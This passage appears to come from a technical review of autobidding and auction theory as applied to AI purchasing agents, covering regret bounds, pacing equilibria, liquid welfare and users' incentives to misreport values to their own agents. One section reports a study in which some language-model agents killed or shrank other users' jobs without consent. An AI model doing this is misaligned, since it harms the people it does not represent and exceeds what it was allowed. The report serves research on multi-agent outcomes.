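With n bidders, no efficient procedure can guarantee that everyone's average regret and overspending per auction shrink in proportion to 1/n^ε, for any fixed ε above zero. Even a very weak guarantee is therefore impossible, since with ε at 0.1, a million bidders would reduce the loss only by a factor of about 4 compared with one. The theorem holds when the number of auctions grows polynomially with n. With exponentially many auctions, the bidders could find an equilibrium by trying every possibility. A matching theorem covers value maximisers with return-on-spend targets.

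The result also applies when a central coordinator sets everyone's multiplier before each auction. Even a company whose agents represent every user in a market and share all their information may therefore be unable to promise each user a result close to her best in hindsight. However, the theorem assumes that every bid is a value times a multiplier, and it is a worst-case result. For any given procedure, there are some markets in which at least one bidder does badly.

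However, difficult markets can look ordinary. Yang and colleagues simulated the rock-paper-scissors market with budgeted utility maximisers and with value maximisers that had return-on-spend targets. They tried continuous adjustment and two step-by-step rules, one of which is essentially the adaptive pacing rule described earlier. The multipliers cycled in every case, and regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions, even when the step size was proportional to 1/√T, the choice behind the square-root guarantee. This kind of rule therefore works well in a stable market but does badly when these three bidders use it against one another.

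In this market, each user usually wins her favourite item by a wide margin, at a price that one rival sets. Afiouni and Kroer identify this situation as unstable. Adding bidders who value the same items similarly would make the market more likely to settle.

### Rivals that plan against a pacing bidder

Every bidder so far has paced its spending, which makes it predictable, and a rival might exploit that. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (April 2026) analyses a pacing bidder against a planner that knows the pacing rule and chooses its bids accordingly. Both are value maximisers with budgets. After each auction, the pacing bidder adds a small step size times (target spend − payment) to its multiplier.

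In one example, scaled into dollars, two bidders compete in second-price auctions with an average budget of $1 per auction. Each bidder's value for each item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. If both pace their bids, each ends up with a multiplier of 1 and gets an average of $2 of value per auction.

The planner can do better by bidding about $1.61 plus 46% of its value for the item. It then bids about $1.61 even for items it has no use for, and wins a third of them. When it loses, its high bid makes the pacing bidder pay more, so the pacing bidder's multiplier drops to about 0.8. That makes the items the planner does want cheaper. The planner gets about $2.15 per auction, a gain of 8%, while the pacing bidder gets about $1.76, a loss of 12%.

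A planner with a budget can sometimes gain more by changing its strategy partway through, for example by spending heavily at first and lightly later. If a rival using this pacing rule adapted instantly to each change, the planner could get at most some amount V per auction. The rival actually adapts more slowly, but over T auctions the planner can still get at most VT plus a term that grows no faster than T^(2/3). Divided by T, that term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the planner gains almost nothing per auction from the rival's slow reactions.

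This protection is unusual. In games without budgets, a planner can exploit several standard learning rules, including gradient descent, by repeatedly changing its behaviour before they adjust, and its extra gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The limit on a planner's extra gain against a pacing bidder requires values drawn from a stable distribution and suitably small steps. It does not cover cases where the pacing bidder's value for an item is positive but vanishingly small compared with the planner's. In first-price auctions, it also assumes that the pacing bidder can only use a single multiplier.

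### A guaranteed share of the wins

A user may care less about a planner's profit than about how much she can still buy. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, give a guarantee for cases where every win is equally valuable, as it might be for equal slots of computing time. The bidder starts by bidding her average budget per auction. After each auction she adds

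(average budget per auction − payment)/√T

to her bid. She can never run out of money this way.

Fikioris and colleagues study a rule that raises a bidder's bid when she loses and lowers it when she wins. They prove that if she uses it, her rivals together can win at most sT + 3√T of the T auctions, where s is their share of the combined budget. This holds in first-price and second-price auctions however the rivals bid, even if they collude, as long as they stay within their budgets. They cannot keep winning cheaply, because each loss raises her bid and makes their next win more expensive. If they let her win to bring her bid down, they give up those auctions.

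Suppose a user has 20% of the combined budget and takes part in 10,000 auctions. Her rivals can win at most 8,000 + 300, so she wins at least 1,700. In 100 auctions, her proportional share would be 20 wins, but the error term is 30, so the theorem doesn't guarantee her any. She needs more than 225 auctions before it does.

If everyone uses this rule in first-price auctions, the wins are also spread evenly over time. After a start-up period, each bidder's wins in any short stretch are within a constant of her proportional share, and bidders with equal budgets take turns. This even spacing would suit a system that gave every user's agent the same number of credits. It is less useful to someone furnishing a room, because it ensures only that she wins often enough, and she may still miss the things she most wants.

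### Agents that reason, change and buy rarely

All of these results are about bidders that follow fixed mathematical rules. A language-model agent might run one of these rules as ordinary code, and the theorems would then apply to it as they do to any autobidder. If it decides each bid by reasoning, it could act like the planner in the last example, provided it recognised that a rival was pacing and could estimate that rival's values and budget. When two such agents bid against each other, neither follows a pacing rule, so the convergence theorems don't cover them.

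In a large market, a bidder may gain little by reasoning about its opponents. *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* gives conditions under which, if all bidders use adaptive pacing, the most that one of them can gain by switching to another strategy becomes negligible as the numbers of auctions and competitors grow. This holds even if the bidder that switches has complete information. Reasoning about opponents is therefore most valuable in small markets, which are also the ones most likely to cycle or to have two stable outcomes.

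Agents from different companies will probably adjust their bids in different ways. The convergence results cover some of this variety, since Afiouni and Kroer allow each bidder her own step size, but the results don't cover a market where one agent paces while another plans. The guarantee from Fikioris and colleagues is safer to rely on here because it holds whatever methods the rivals use.

Afiouni and Kroer assume that spending targets and the distribution of values stay fixed. But an update that changed how a popular AI model judges quality could shift the values of thousands of agents on the same day. The equilibrium would move, and all the bidders would have to adjust again. If errors shrink by a fifth each round, they fall to about a tenth of their original size after ten rounds, so a market that adjusts every half-hour could recover within a day. In a market with two stable outcomes,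 the same update could move it from one to the other, and users who lost goods as a result might not regain them after the next update.

Many agents will also buy too rarely to learn from their own results. The company that runs such an agent could instead estimate the agent's multiplier from the prices that all the company's users have faced. If most buyers are small and buy only occasionally, no single agent's bids affect prices much, so estimates based on past prices could work well. But if one company runs most of the agents and adjusts them all using the same data, their bids will move together, and past prices may no longer predict future ones.

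## How efficient the outcome is, and by whose measure

The fourth premise is that the outcome is efficient in a sense users care about. Stability doesn't settle this, because bids that never settle can still deliver most items to users who value them highly, and a stable market can waste nearly half of what it could provide. Theorists have proved a good deal about efficiency using their usual measure, liquid welfare, but it ignores some things that matter to users.

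### Liquid welfare and the price of anarchy

Liquid welfare caps each bidder's value at her budget. A user who receives goods worth $80 to her therefore contributes $50 if her budget is $50, and the full $80 if her budget is $100. For a bidder with a return-on-spend target, Aggarwal and colleagues first divide her value by the target, because with a target of 2 she would pay at most $40 for goods worth $80.

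*Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) proposed liquid welfare as the measure. Liquid welfare is the most that a seller who knew every buyer's values and budget could charge for an outcome. He could charge each buyer at most the lower of her budget and her value for what she receives. If buyers had no budgets, the sum of these charges would be the outcome's total value to them.

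The price of anarchy is the best achievable liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best achievable liquid welfare. The ratio is for the worst market of a given kind, so a typical market may do much better.

The sum of values would be a more natural measure, but no truthful auction can guarantee much of it once bidders have budgets. Dobzinski and Paes Leme sketch the proof. Suppose ten bidders have $1 each, and an auction for one divisible item guarantees at least a fifth of the greatest possible total value. If one bidder's value is far larger than the others', she must get about a fifth of the item or more. Now suppose all ten have values in the thousands. Any of them could claim a value in the billions, and the lie would cost her at most her $1 budget. To make honesty optimal, the auction must already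 give each of them almost a fifth of the item, which is impossible with ten bidders. The best possible guarantee is a tenth, which the auctioneer can achieve by giving the item to a random bidder for free.

The same problem arises in auctions that aren't truthful. *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (2021) uses liquid welfare because, at equilibrium, the sum of values can be arbitrarily far below its maximum. For example, a user with $1 who values an item at $1 million will lose it to anyone willing and able to pay $2.

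### A bargain that crowds out another user

Even without budgets, value maximisers can waste half of the possible value. Suppose two of them bid in second-price auctions, each with a return-on-spend target of 1.

| | Item a | Item b |
|---|---|---|
| Value to bidder 1 | $100 | $1 |
| Value to bidder 2 | $0 | $100 |

The best division gives each bidder its favourite item, for a total value of $200. But suppose bidder 1 has a multiplier of 102 and so bids $102 for item b, while bidder 2 bids its full value of $100. Bidder 1 gets item a free, because nobody else wants it, and wins item b for $100. Its items are worth $101 to it and cost $100, so it meets its target. Bidder 2 would have to pay $102 to win item b, which would break its target. Neither bidder can do better, and the total value is $101.

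In the standard version, bidder 1 values item b at a tiny amount ε, the other two positive values are 1, and welfare is 1 + ε instead of 2. The bargain on item a offsets the loss on item b, as the cheap lamp offset the overpriced mirror in the furnishing example. The agent's own user bore the cost in that example, but here another user also loses an item she wanted.

This market also has a good equilibrium. If bidder 2 bids $150 for item b and bidder 1 bids only $1, bidder 2 wins, and bidder 1 can't afford to outbid it. But many autobidders raise their multipliers as long as the value they get exceeds what they pay. Bidder 1 pays nothing for item a, so its multiplier would keep rising until bidder 2 had to pay more than $100 for item b and lowered its bid.

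Steering bidders towards the good equilibria can be hard for a platform. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) build markets containing many copies of this example and prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium achieves even 51% of the best possible welfare. Finding some equilibrium in these markets is easy, so the difficulty is entirely in finding a good one.

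Minimum prices can make the outcome more efficient if the platform knows what items are worth to the bidders. With a minimum price of $80 for item a, bidder 1 would have only $20 of slack and could not pay $100 for item b. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, if the platform's estimate of each value is between 80% and 100% of the true value, minimum prices based on these estimates lower the price of anarchy from 2 to at most 1.2. An ad platform can estimate clicks well enough to try this, but a shop that knew what a lamp was worth to each user could also use that information to charge the user more.

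### Why the loss stops at half

*Autobidding with Constraints* (2019) introduced the factor of 2 as a general bound for truthful auctions in which each bidder uses the optimal bidding formula. For second-price auctions, the argument compares the equilibrium with the best division of the items when bidders are value maximisers with targets of 1 and multipliers of at least 1.

If an item goes to the same bidder in the actual allocation and the best possible one, no value is lost on it. If someone else wins it, the winner pays at least the bid of the bidder who should have had it, and that bid is at least what the item was worth to her. Total payments are therefore at least the value of all misallocated items to the bidders who should have had them. The return targets keep total payments at or below the total value received, so the value of the misallocated items to those bidders is also at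 most the total value received. The best possible total is then at most twice the actual one.

A similar argument works for a pacing equilibrium with budgets. A bidder who has spent her whole budget contributes as much liquid welfare as she can. A bidder with money left bids her full value for each item, so anyone who beats her pays at least that much.

### Guarantees when bids never settle

Gaitonde and colleagues prove a lower bound on efficiency that holds even if bidders never reach an equilibrium. If all bidders use adaptive pacing, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, minus an error that shrinks towards zero per auction as the number of auctions grows. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions, as well as the generalised second-price auctions that sell ranked ad positions.

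Every bidder must use this rule or a closely related one, and none may bid above value. The values in each auction must also come from the same distribution, independently of earlier auctions. They can be correlated across bidders, as when everyone wants a popular item. But a user who has just bought a kettle has little interest in another, so her values would depend on earlier auctions and break this condition.

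*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to value maximisers with both a budget and a return target. Its autobidder keeps a multiplier for each constraint, bids the lower of the two resulting amounts, and then updates both multipliers. The guarantee again requires everyone to use the same algorithm, which is plausible when one platform supplies all the autobidders but less so when users bring agents from different companies.

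The shared rule matters because low regret alone doesn't guarantee high liquid welfare. Gaitonde and colleagues show that in second-price auctions with budgets, every bidder can have low regret while liquid welfare is arbitrarily poor. Overbidding can cause this even without budgets. Suppose a user who values each item at $1 always bids $100, and a user who values each item at $100 bids nothing. The first gets everything free, and the second would gain nothing by paying $100, so neither has any regret. Yet the market achieves only 1% of the possible value. Individual and collective results also diverged in Gaitonde and colleagues' simulations, which were based on Bing's auction data. When every bidder used a popular optimisation method called Adam instead of the shared rule, regret grew more slowly but liquid welfare fell.

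For first-price auctions, a welfare guarantee holds under weaker assumptions. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) shows that liquid welfare is at least 1/2.41, or about 41%, of the best possible if each budgeted utility maximiser does at least as well as the best fixed multiplier would have done in hindsight. Values can follow any pattern, and each bidder can use any method that meets this condition.

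A mixed population of agents is guaranteed the factor of 2.41 only if the market is predictable enough for all of them to bid well. This condition is hard to meet if values can follow any pattern. If the most valuable item is worth five times the average budget per auction, Fikioris and Tardos's algorithm guarantees each bidder only about a fifth of what it would have earned with the best multiplier. The factor for the whole market is then about 5.5.

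The guarantees can also hold when the people giving instructions behave strategically in some ways. Feng and colleagues prove that if advertisers choose their budgets strategically and each settles on one budget, equilibrium still achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. The guarantee falls to a quarter if advertisers randomise or are unsure about their rivals. It also requires that advertisers can declare a budget. If they can state only a value per click or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

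### First-price auctions with different kinds of bidder

In first-price auctions, the price of anarchy depends on the bidders' goals and constraints. The table covers the case where bidders can choose a separate bid for each item.

| Bidders | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Utility maximisers without budgets | 1.58 |
| Value maximisers with return targets | 2 |
| Both kinds together, with return targets | 2.188 |
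| Utility maximisers with budgets | 2.188 |
| Value maximisers with budgets and return targets | The number of bidders |

A mixture of the two kinds of bidder can do worse than either kind alone. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues refine these results using λ, the weight a bidder gives to money in the hybrid objective. In markets with return targets, the factor is 2 if no bidder's λ is above 0.79, and it rises towards 2.188 as the highest λ approaches 1. If every bidder's λ is at least 0.741, their bound is about 1.82 or less. By this measure, a market in which every agent tries to save its user money has a better guarantee than one in which some agents save and others spend their whole budget.

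*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) derives a factor for budgeted utility maximisers of 2 in second-price auctions, 2.582 in generalised second-price auctions and 3 in auctions where losers also pay their bids. The first two figures assume that bidders don't overbid. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the factor has no fixed bound for value maximisers with return targets in generalised second-price auctions.

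The last row of the table comes from *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (Liaw, Mehta and Zhu, 2023). Suppose ten users have $10 each, and each values the same single item at $100. If one user gets the item, liquid welfare is $10. If each user instead gets a 10% chance of winning, each chance is worth $10 on average, and liquid welfare is $100. An auction that always gives the item to one user with certainty can therefore achieve only a tenth of the liquid welfare that a random allocation would.

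Either way, one person gets the item and the expected total value is $100. The tenfold difference arises because the measure applies the cap to each user's average value, not to what she receives. The factor returns to 2 when Liaw and colleagues compare the auction with the best assignment that doesn't use lotteries, or when no item is worth more to a bidder than her whole budget. The second condition is a mild assumption for an ad worth a few cents, but it fails for a user who has $200 and needs a laptop worth $1,000 to her.

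If each bidder uses a single multiplier, the factor equals the number of bidders even in the comparison without lotteries, because a multiplier high enough to win one item may also win others that the bidder can't pay for. Randomising the auction can fix this problem. Liaw and colleagues describe a first-price auction in which a bidder's chance of winning is proportional to a power of her bid, and prove that its factor approaches 2 as the power increases.

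All of these guarantees assume private values. When one bidder's value depends on what other bidders know, Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) show that both first-price and second-price auctions can be arbitrarily inefficient for autobidders. They restore the factor of 2 with a modified second-price auction that uses several signals about value to decide who wins.

### What a capped measure misses

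Suppose two users want the same lamp. One values it at $100 but has only $30, and the other values it at $40 and has $100. Giving the lamp to the first user produces $30 of liquid welfare and giving it to the second produces $40, so the second user should get it by this measure, even though it is worth $60 more to the first. An auction would have the same outcome, since the first user can't bid above $30, and would therefore be efficient in terms of liquid welfare.

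If the item were divisible, the formula in Dobzinski and Paes Leme would give the first user 30% of it and the second user 70%, for a liquid welfare of $58. That split might suit computing time, but a lamp can't be usefully divided.

Liquid welfare is also $50 in all three equilibria of the earlier example, in which two users have $25 each. Each user receives at least $75 of value in every equilibrium, so each counts for her full budget of $25. The total value, however, is $200 in the equal equilibrium and $187.50 in the lopsided ones. Liquid welfare would still be $50 if each user received the item she wanted less, for a total value of only $100.

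Liquid welfare is as high as it can be whenever every user spends her whole budget on goods worth at least what they cost, because each user then counts for her full budget. It also equals the seller's revenue. A market of value maximisers with tight budgets can therefore be fully efficient by this measure just by collecting all their money, whoever receives the goods.

Liquid welfare sometimes ranks outcomes in the opposite order from total value. *Throttling Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2021) gives a second-price example, shown here with ten items. Ten users each want a different item, worth $10 to them. An eleventh user has a budget of $100 and values every item at $100. She wins all ten for $10 each, and liquid welfare is $100. The highest possible liquid welfare is $190, reached when she gets one item and the other nine go to the users who want them. With more items, the ratio between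 the two approaches 2, so this is a worst case for liquid welfare. Yet total value is $1,000 at the equilibrium and $190 at the liquid optimum.

Payments don't enter the measure either, though users care about them. In the epsilon example, the two bidders together pay $100 for goods worth $101 at the bad equilibrium, and $1 for goods worth $200 at the good one. Welfare is about half as large at the bad equilibrium, but the bidders' joint surplus falls from $199 to $1. Users can therefore learn very little from a guarantee of half the liquid welfare about whether they will get good value for their money.

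### The case for the measure

Dobzinski and Paes Leme defend the cap for markets like advertising, where bidders who bring more money help keep the market healthy. But they say allocating hospital beds or access to doctors by ability to pay would be morally repugnant.

Gaitonde and colleagues add that liquid welfare has a standard economic meaning, because it is the most that bidders would jointly pay for what they receive. It equals ordinary welfare when budgets are unlimited, and it still makes sense for bidders who want clicks rather than profit. Another possible defence comes from the proof about ten bidders with $1 each. A user with $30 can claim that a lamp is worth $100 or $100,000 to her, and no auction can test either claim by charging her that much, because she has only $30.

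How convincing this is depends on where the budget comes from. A firm that gives its advertising campaign $30 has chosen that amount and could usually find more if the expected return justified it. A person may have only $30 because she is poor, and the measure then gives less weight to what she wants because of her poverty. Giving every user the same number of artificial credits would remove the effect of wealth, but the measure would still leave out any value above the cap, as it did in the earlier example, where the two users had equal budgets.

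First-price pacing equilibria maximise the objective in the Eisenberg–Gale program, which is a better measure in that example. Because it uses the logarithms of users' values, it is higher for the equal equilibrium than for the lopsided ones. Richer users still count for more, but a user's gains continue to matter after her value exceeds her budget.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

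Experiments with language models have so far tested group outcomes mostly outside auctions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user her own agent with having a single coordinator serve every user. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings, with up to five models tested in each: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the sol and terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. The table shows average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the separate agents could message one another.

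| What the users shared | Score | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget of AI tokens | Share of best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for merging code before a release | Share of best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents assembled a shared food order or booking in which one user had made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Messages often arrived too late. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the purchase had been sent the request or represented the user who made it. But the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of those completed orders and bookings.

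Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With the shared token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the total could rise at those users' expense.

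None of these settings was an auction. Agents shared a resource without individual budgets, bids or prices, and could show how much a job mattered only by describing it or acting on it. The coordinator saw every user's request, whereas an auction works with separate bids. In the token and code settings, the researchers assigned each job a value and added up the value completed, without capping it at what anyone could pay. The 30% for separate agents therefore can't be compared with the theoretical guarantee of half the liquid welfare.

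Prices might fix some of these failures. In the code queue, separate agents merged the more valuable of two changes first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. An auction would rank the changes by bid, and under second-price rules an agent that displaced another user's job would pay for doing so. Simple instructions also improved results. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent announce which change to drop, the group reached 97% of the best achievable value. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator. But neither a price nor a ranking helps a user whose agent never acts, and nine out of ten Sonnet 5 agents never acted when sixteen users shared a token budget.

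## Whether users should instruct their own agents honestly

The user who had $100 to furnish a room would have gained $10 by telling her value-maximising agent that she had only $60, because the agent would then not have bought the overpriced mirror. The argument for applying autobidding theory to AI agents assumes that users have no reason to lie to their own agents. Several results show that they often have one, even when the agent does its best for them.

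### The game between users

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, describe a game in which each user tells her agent something about herself, such as what an item is worth to her. The agents then compete many times, each pursuing the goal its user described. Each user judges the result by her real values, whatever she told her agent. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game manipulation-free if honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user could gain by lying while the others are honest.

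A user's honesty with her agent is different from the honesty of the agent's bids. She can tell the agent her true value and have it bid half of that, or lie to an agent that bids exactly what she told it. In a second-price auction, an honest bid is best against any given rival bids, but it doesn't follow that a user should be honest with a program that will bid thousands of times against other programs that learn.

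A user can gain by lying to her own agent even if it has low regret. Low regret means that the agent gets nearly as much as possible given what its rivals do, but it doesn't account for how the rivals' agents respond to its actions. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two competing firms whose agents decide how much to produce. With profits scaled so that each firm earns $100 when both are honest, one firm can raise its profit to $112.50 by understating its production costs to its agent by a quarter. Its agent then produces too much, but the other firm's agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the mistake. If both firms lie to maximize their own profits, each earns only $72.

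### Learning agents in second-price auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan also study auctions, in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021). Two users want the same kind of item, which is sold in repeated auctions, and its value to each user never changes. Each user's agent bids using multiplicative weights, a standard learning method. The agent keeps a weight for every possible bid up to the value its user reported, picks bids at random in proportion to the weights, and after each auction raises the weights of the bids that would have done well.

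Suppose user 1 values the item at $40 and user 2 values it at $50. If both are honest, user 2's agent soon learns to bid above $40 and wins almost every auction, so user 1 gains almost nothing. If user 1 instead claims a value of $100, her agent learns to bid above $50 and wins almost every auction. She would lose money if she had to pay $50 each time, but in simulation the average price is about $27, so she gains about $13 per auction.

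The price is low because the losing agent stops learning. At first, user 2's agent bids almost at random between $0 and $50. Once user 1's agent always bids more than $50, every bid user 2's agent can make loses and earns nothing, so its weights stop changing and its bids stay spread over the whole range. Under second-price rules, those losing bids set the price. The average price is a little above $25 because user 2's agent won a few early auctions with its higher bids, which gave those bids more weight. The more user 1 exaggerates, the fewer of these early auctions she loses and the less she pays later.

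Kolumbus and Nisan prove that with two such agents, the user who reports the higher value ends up winning every auction, at an average price strictly below the other user's reported value. The item can therefore go to the user who wants it less. User 2 could push the average price above $40 by reporting a value of around $80, but she would still lose the auctions and gain nothing.

The result depends on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan report that earlier work showed agents learn to bid their values, as the textbook predicts, if they first bid at random for long enough. They also expect the effect on prices to be smaller when there are many advertisers whose values vary.

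### Learning agents in first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the losing agent learns to raise its bids whenever the winner bids less than the loser's value, because a slightly higher bid would have won at a profit. The winner's agent learns not to bid more than it needs to. As a result, the winning bid settles close to the lower of the two reported values.

The users are then in effect in a second-price auction, where the user who reports the higher value wins and pays the amount the other reported. If user 1, whose true value is $40, claims $100, she wins at about $50 and loses about $10 each time, so she should report $40. With these agents, honesty is best in the first-price auction but not in the second-price one, which is the reverse of the textbook result for people who bid for themselves.

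The proof covers two bidders with fixed values and assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down. Their agents must also be "mean-based", meaning they rarely use a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far. Agents that use multiplicative weights meet this condition.

When values vary from item to item, instructing an agent honestly may not be best for the user in first-price auctions either. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms* considers a seller who lowers the minimum price partway through.

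*Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) gives an example in which the minimum price falls from $25 to $12.50 (scaled so that the highest value is $100). A mean-based agent learns to bid well for items worth about $25 but doesn't use what it learned when bidding for items worth $50 or more, so its user can gain by misreporting her values. Such changes are likely in practice because the sequences of minimum prices that earn the seller the most cause this problem. The paper also offers an algorithm that does apply what it learns at one value to others, and proves that users should report their values to it honestly.

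Users can also gain at the platform's expense by misreporting their values when it sells two ad positions under first-price rules. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two users with equal values and fitted a formula to the results. In the equilibrium of the users' game, one user exaggerates as much as she can and the other reports about 54% of her real value. Together they keep 89% of the value. The platform gets the other 11%, compared with the 31% it gets when both users are honest. Both users lose money if they both exaggerate.

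### Understating a budget or a target

Advertisers usually report a budget or a target, not a value for each item. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) ask whether a value maximiser can gain by misreporting its budget or target. In an example adapted from theirs, two users compete for four items in second-price auctions, and each autobidder uses a single multiplier.

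| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to user 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to user 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

User 1 has $20 and user 2 has $49. If both report their budgets honestly, there is an equilibrium with multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91, in which user 1 wins the first two items, worth $42.10, for $19.11. If user 1 instead reports a budget of $10, there is an equilibrium with multipliers of 1 and about 0.22, in which she wins the first three items, worth $72.10, for $10.

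She gets more for less because her higher multiplier raises the price of item 3 beyond what user 2 can afford. User 2 would have to pay $50 for items 3 and 4 together, $1 more than she has. User 2's multiplier therefore stays low, and her low bids keep the first three items cheap.

But the better outcome is also an equilibrium when user 1 reports her full $20, since adding item 4 would bring her spending to almost $32. Understating her budget helps only if it moves the autobidders from the worse equilibrium to the better one. Alimohammadi and colleagues' first-price example also has several equilibria for the same budgets.

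Alimohammadi and colleagues call an auction incentive compatible for autobidding if, at every equilibrium, advertisers do best by instructing their autobidders honestly. They prove that neither first-price nor second-price auctions meet this definition in general, whether advertisers set budgets or cost targets. Both formats do meet it when two advertisers' values are closely enough aligned across items.

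First-price auctions also give advertisers no incentive to misreport their budgets if every autobidder has to use a single multiplier. Reporting a larger budget then never reduces the value an advertiser gets, so she has no reason to understate it, and overstating it could make her spend more than she has. But a single multiplier is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might get around the restriction by splitting her campaign into several with different budgets.

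Users may also be tempted to misstate their return targets. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, show that an advertiser in a second-price market can get more value by demanding a stricter return. In the rock-paper-scissors market, for example, a lower bid from user 1's autobidder sets off a chain of reactions that makes her favourite item cheaper. They find that first-price markets largely avoid the problem.

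Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that Alimohammadi and colleagues use too strict a test, which compares the worst equilibrium after an honest report with the best one after a lie. A cautious advertiser would compare the worst equilibrium under each report, and an optimistic one would compare the best. Liaw and Zhu prove that in second-price auctions neither kind of advertiser gains by reporting a stricter cost target than her real one.

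For the cautious advertiser, the proof starts with her worst equilibrium under honesty and constructs an equilibrium under the stricter target in which she wins no additional items. Some of the bids in it are infinite, and the proof doesn't show that real autobidders would ever reach this equilibrium. The result also doesn't cover advertisers with budgets, and if each autobidder uses a single multiplier, it applies only to two advertisers. An advertiser who can try a new target every week doesn't have to reason about worst cases, because she can keep whichever target works best.

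### Choosing a budget to save money

Users who want to keep some of their money have a stronger reason to understate their budgets. Feng and colleagues study first-price auctions in which an autobidder accepts only a budget and a maximum bid, and bids as high as these allow. The two users from the earlier example each value their favourite item at $100 and the other at $50. If each has $50 and both instruct their autobidders honestly, each pays $50 for her favourite and gains $50.

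Now suppose user 1 declares a budget of $25. Her autobidder bids $25 for her favourite, which ties with user 2's bid. User 2 is already spending her whole budget on the other item, so user 1 still wins, and her gain rises to $75. User 2 then has the same reason to declare less. Feng and colleagues prove that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, so whatever budgets the two users declare, at least one would do better by declaring a different budget.

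If all the items are identical, a pure equilibrium always exists, but there can be several equilibria with very different prices. Suppose two users with plenty of money each value a large batch of identical units at $100. In one equilibrium, both declare a budget of $100, the batch costs $100 and neither gains anything. In another, both declare a budget of $25, and each pays $25 for half the batch, a gain of $25.

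Even with these strategic reports, a pure equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. The proof has two cases for a user who gets much less than she would in the best allocation. If the prices she faces are low, she could gain by declaring a larger budget, so the users are not at an equilibrium. If the prices are high, the other users' payments are large enough to account for the lost welfare.

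The first part of that argument requires that prices don't jump when a user spends a little more. Prices jump only when she already has most of an item. Against a rival who declares $1, a budget of $9 buys 90% of an item, but 99% costs $99.

Feng and colleagues point out that a value maximiser has no reason to understate her budget in this game, because she would give up items to save money she has no use for. The other users want to save money, but the autobidder has no setting for "spend less if you can", so they understate their budgets to make it spend less.

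### The most a user can gain by lying

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) turns this idea into a general formula. A user's report affects the market only through what it makes her agent do. The most she can gain by lying is therefore the difference in value to her between the best action in the agent's range, meaning the actions that some report could produce, and the action that her honest report produces. This difference is the agent's *within-range regret*. Honesty is optimal exactly when an honest report leads the agent to pick the best action in its range, which is what Dube means by loyalty.

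For example, suppose a user values an item at $200 and enters a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. A bid of b wins with probability b/300, so her expected surplus is (200 − b) × b/300, which is highest when b is $100. A loyal agent bids half the value she reports, up to $300. The platform then applies a soft cap that counts only 40% of any part of a bid above $40, so a bid of $100 becomes $40 + 0.4 × $60 = $64.

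| Reported value | Agent's bid | Bid after the cap | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (honest) | $100 | $64 | $29.01 |
| $380 | $190 | $100 | $33.33 |

Reporting $380 restores the bid she wanted and gains her $4.32. Without the cap, she would get $33.33 by reporting honestly and could not get more by lying.

Dube proves that this conflict is unavoidable when there is a single best bid. If a cap prevents an honest report from producing that bid but a false report still can, the user has a reason to lie. A hard cap of $40 removes that reason, because no report can produce a higher bid, but it lowers her expected surplus to $21.33.

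A soft cap may not restrain bidding. Suppose agents in a second-price auction bid whatever value their users report, and a soft cap then reduces those bids. If every user exaggerates enough to cancel the reduction, the winners and prices are the same as they would be with honest reports and no cap. A user who reported honestly would then be the only one bidding below their true value.

The formula also helps explain why the type of agent can change which auction format makes honesty the user's best choice. With an agent that simply bids the reported value, honesty is best in a second-price auction. In the first-price example without a cap, the same agent would bid $200 for an item worth $200 and the user would gain nothing, so the user should report $100. With Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents, honesty is best in the first-price auction instead.

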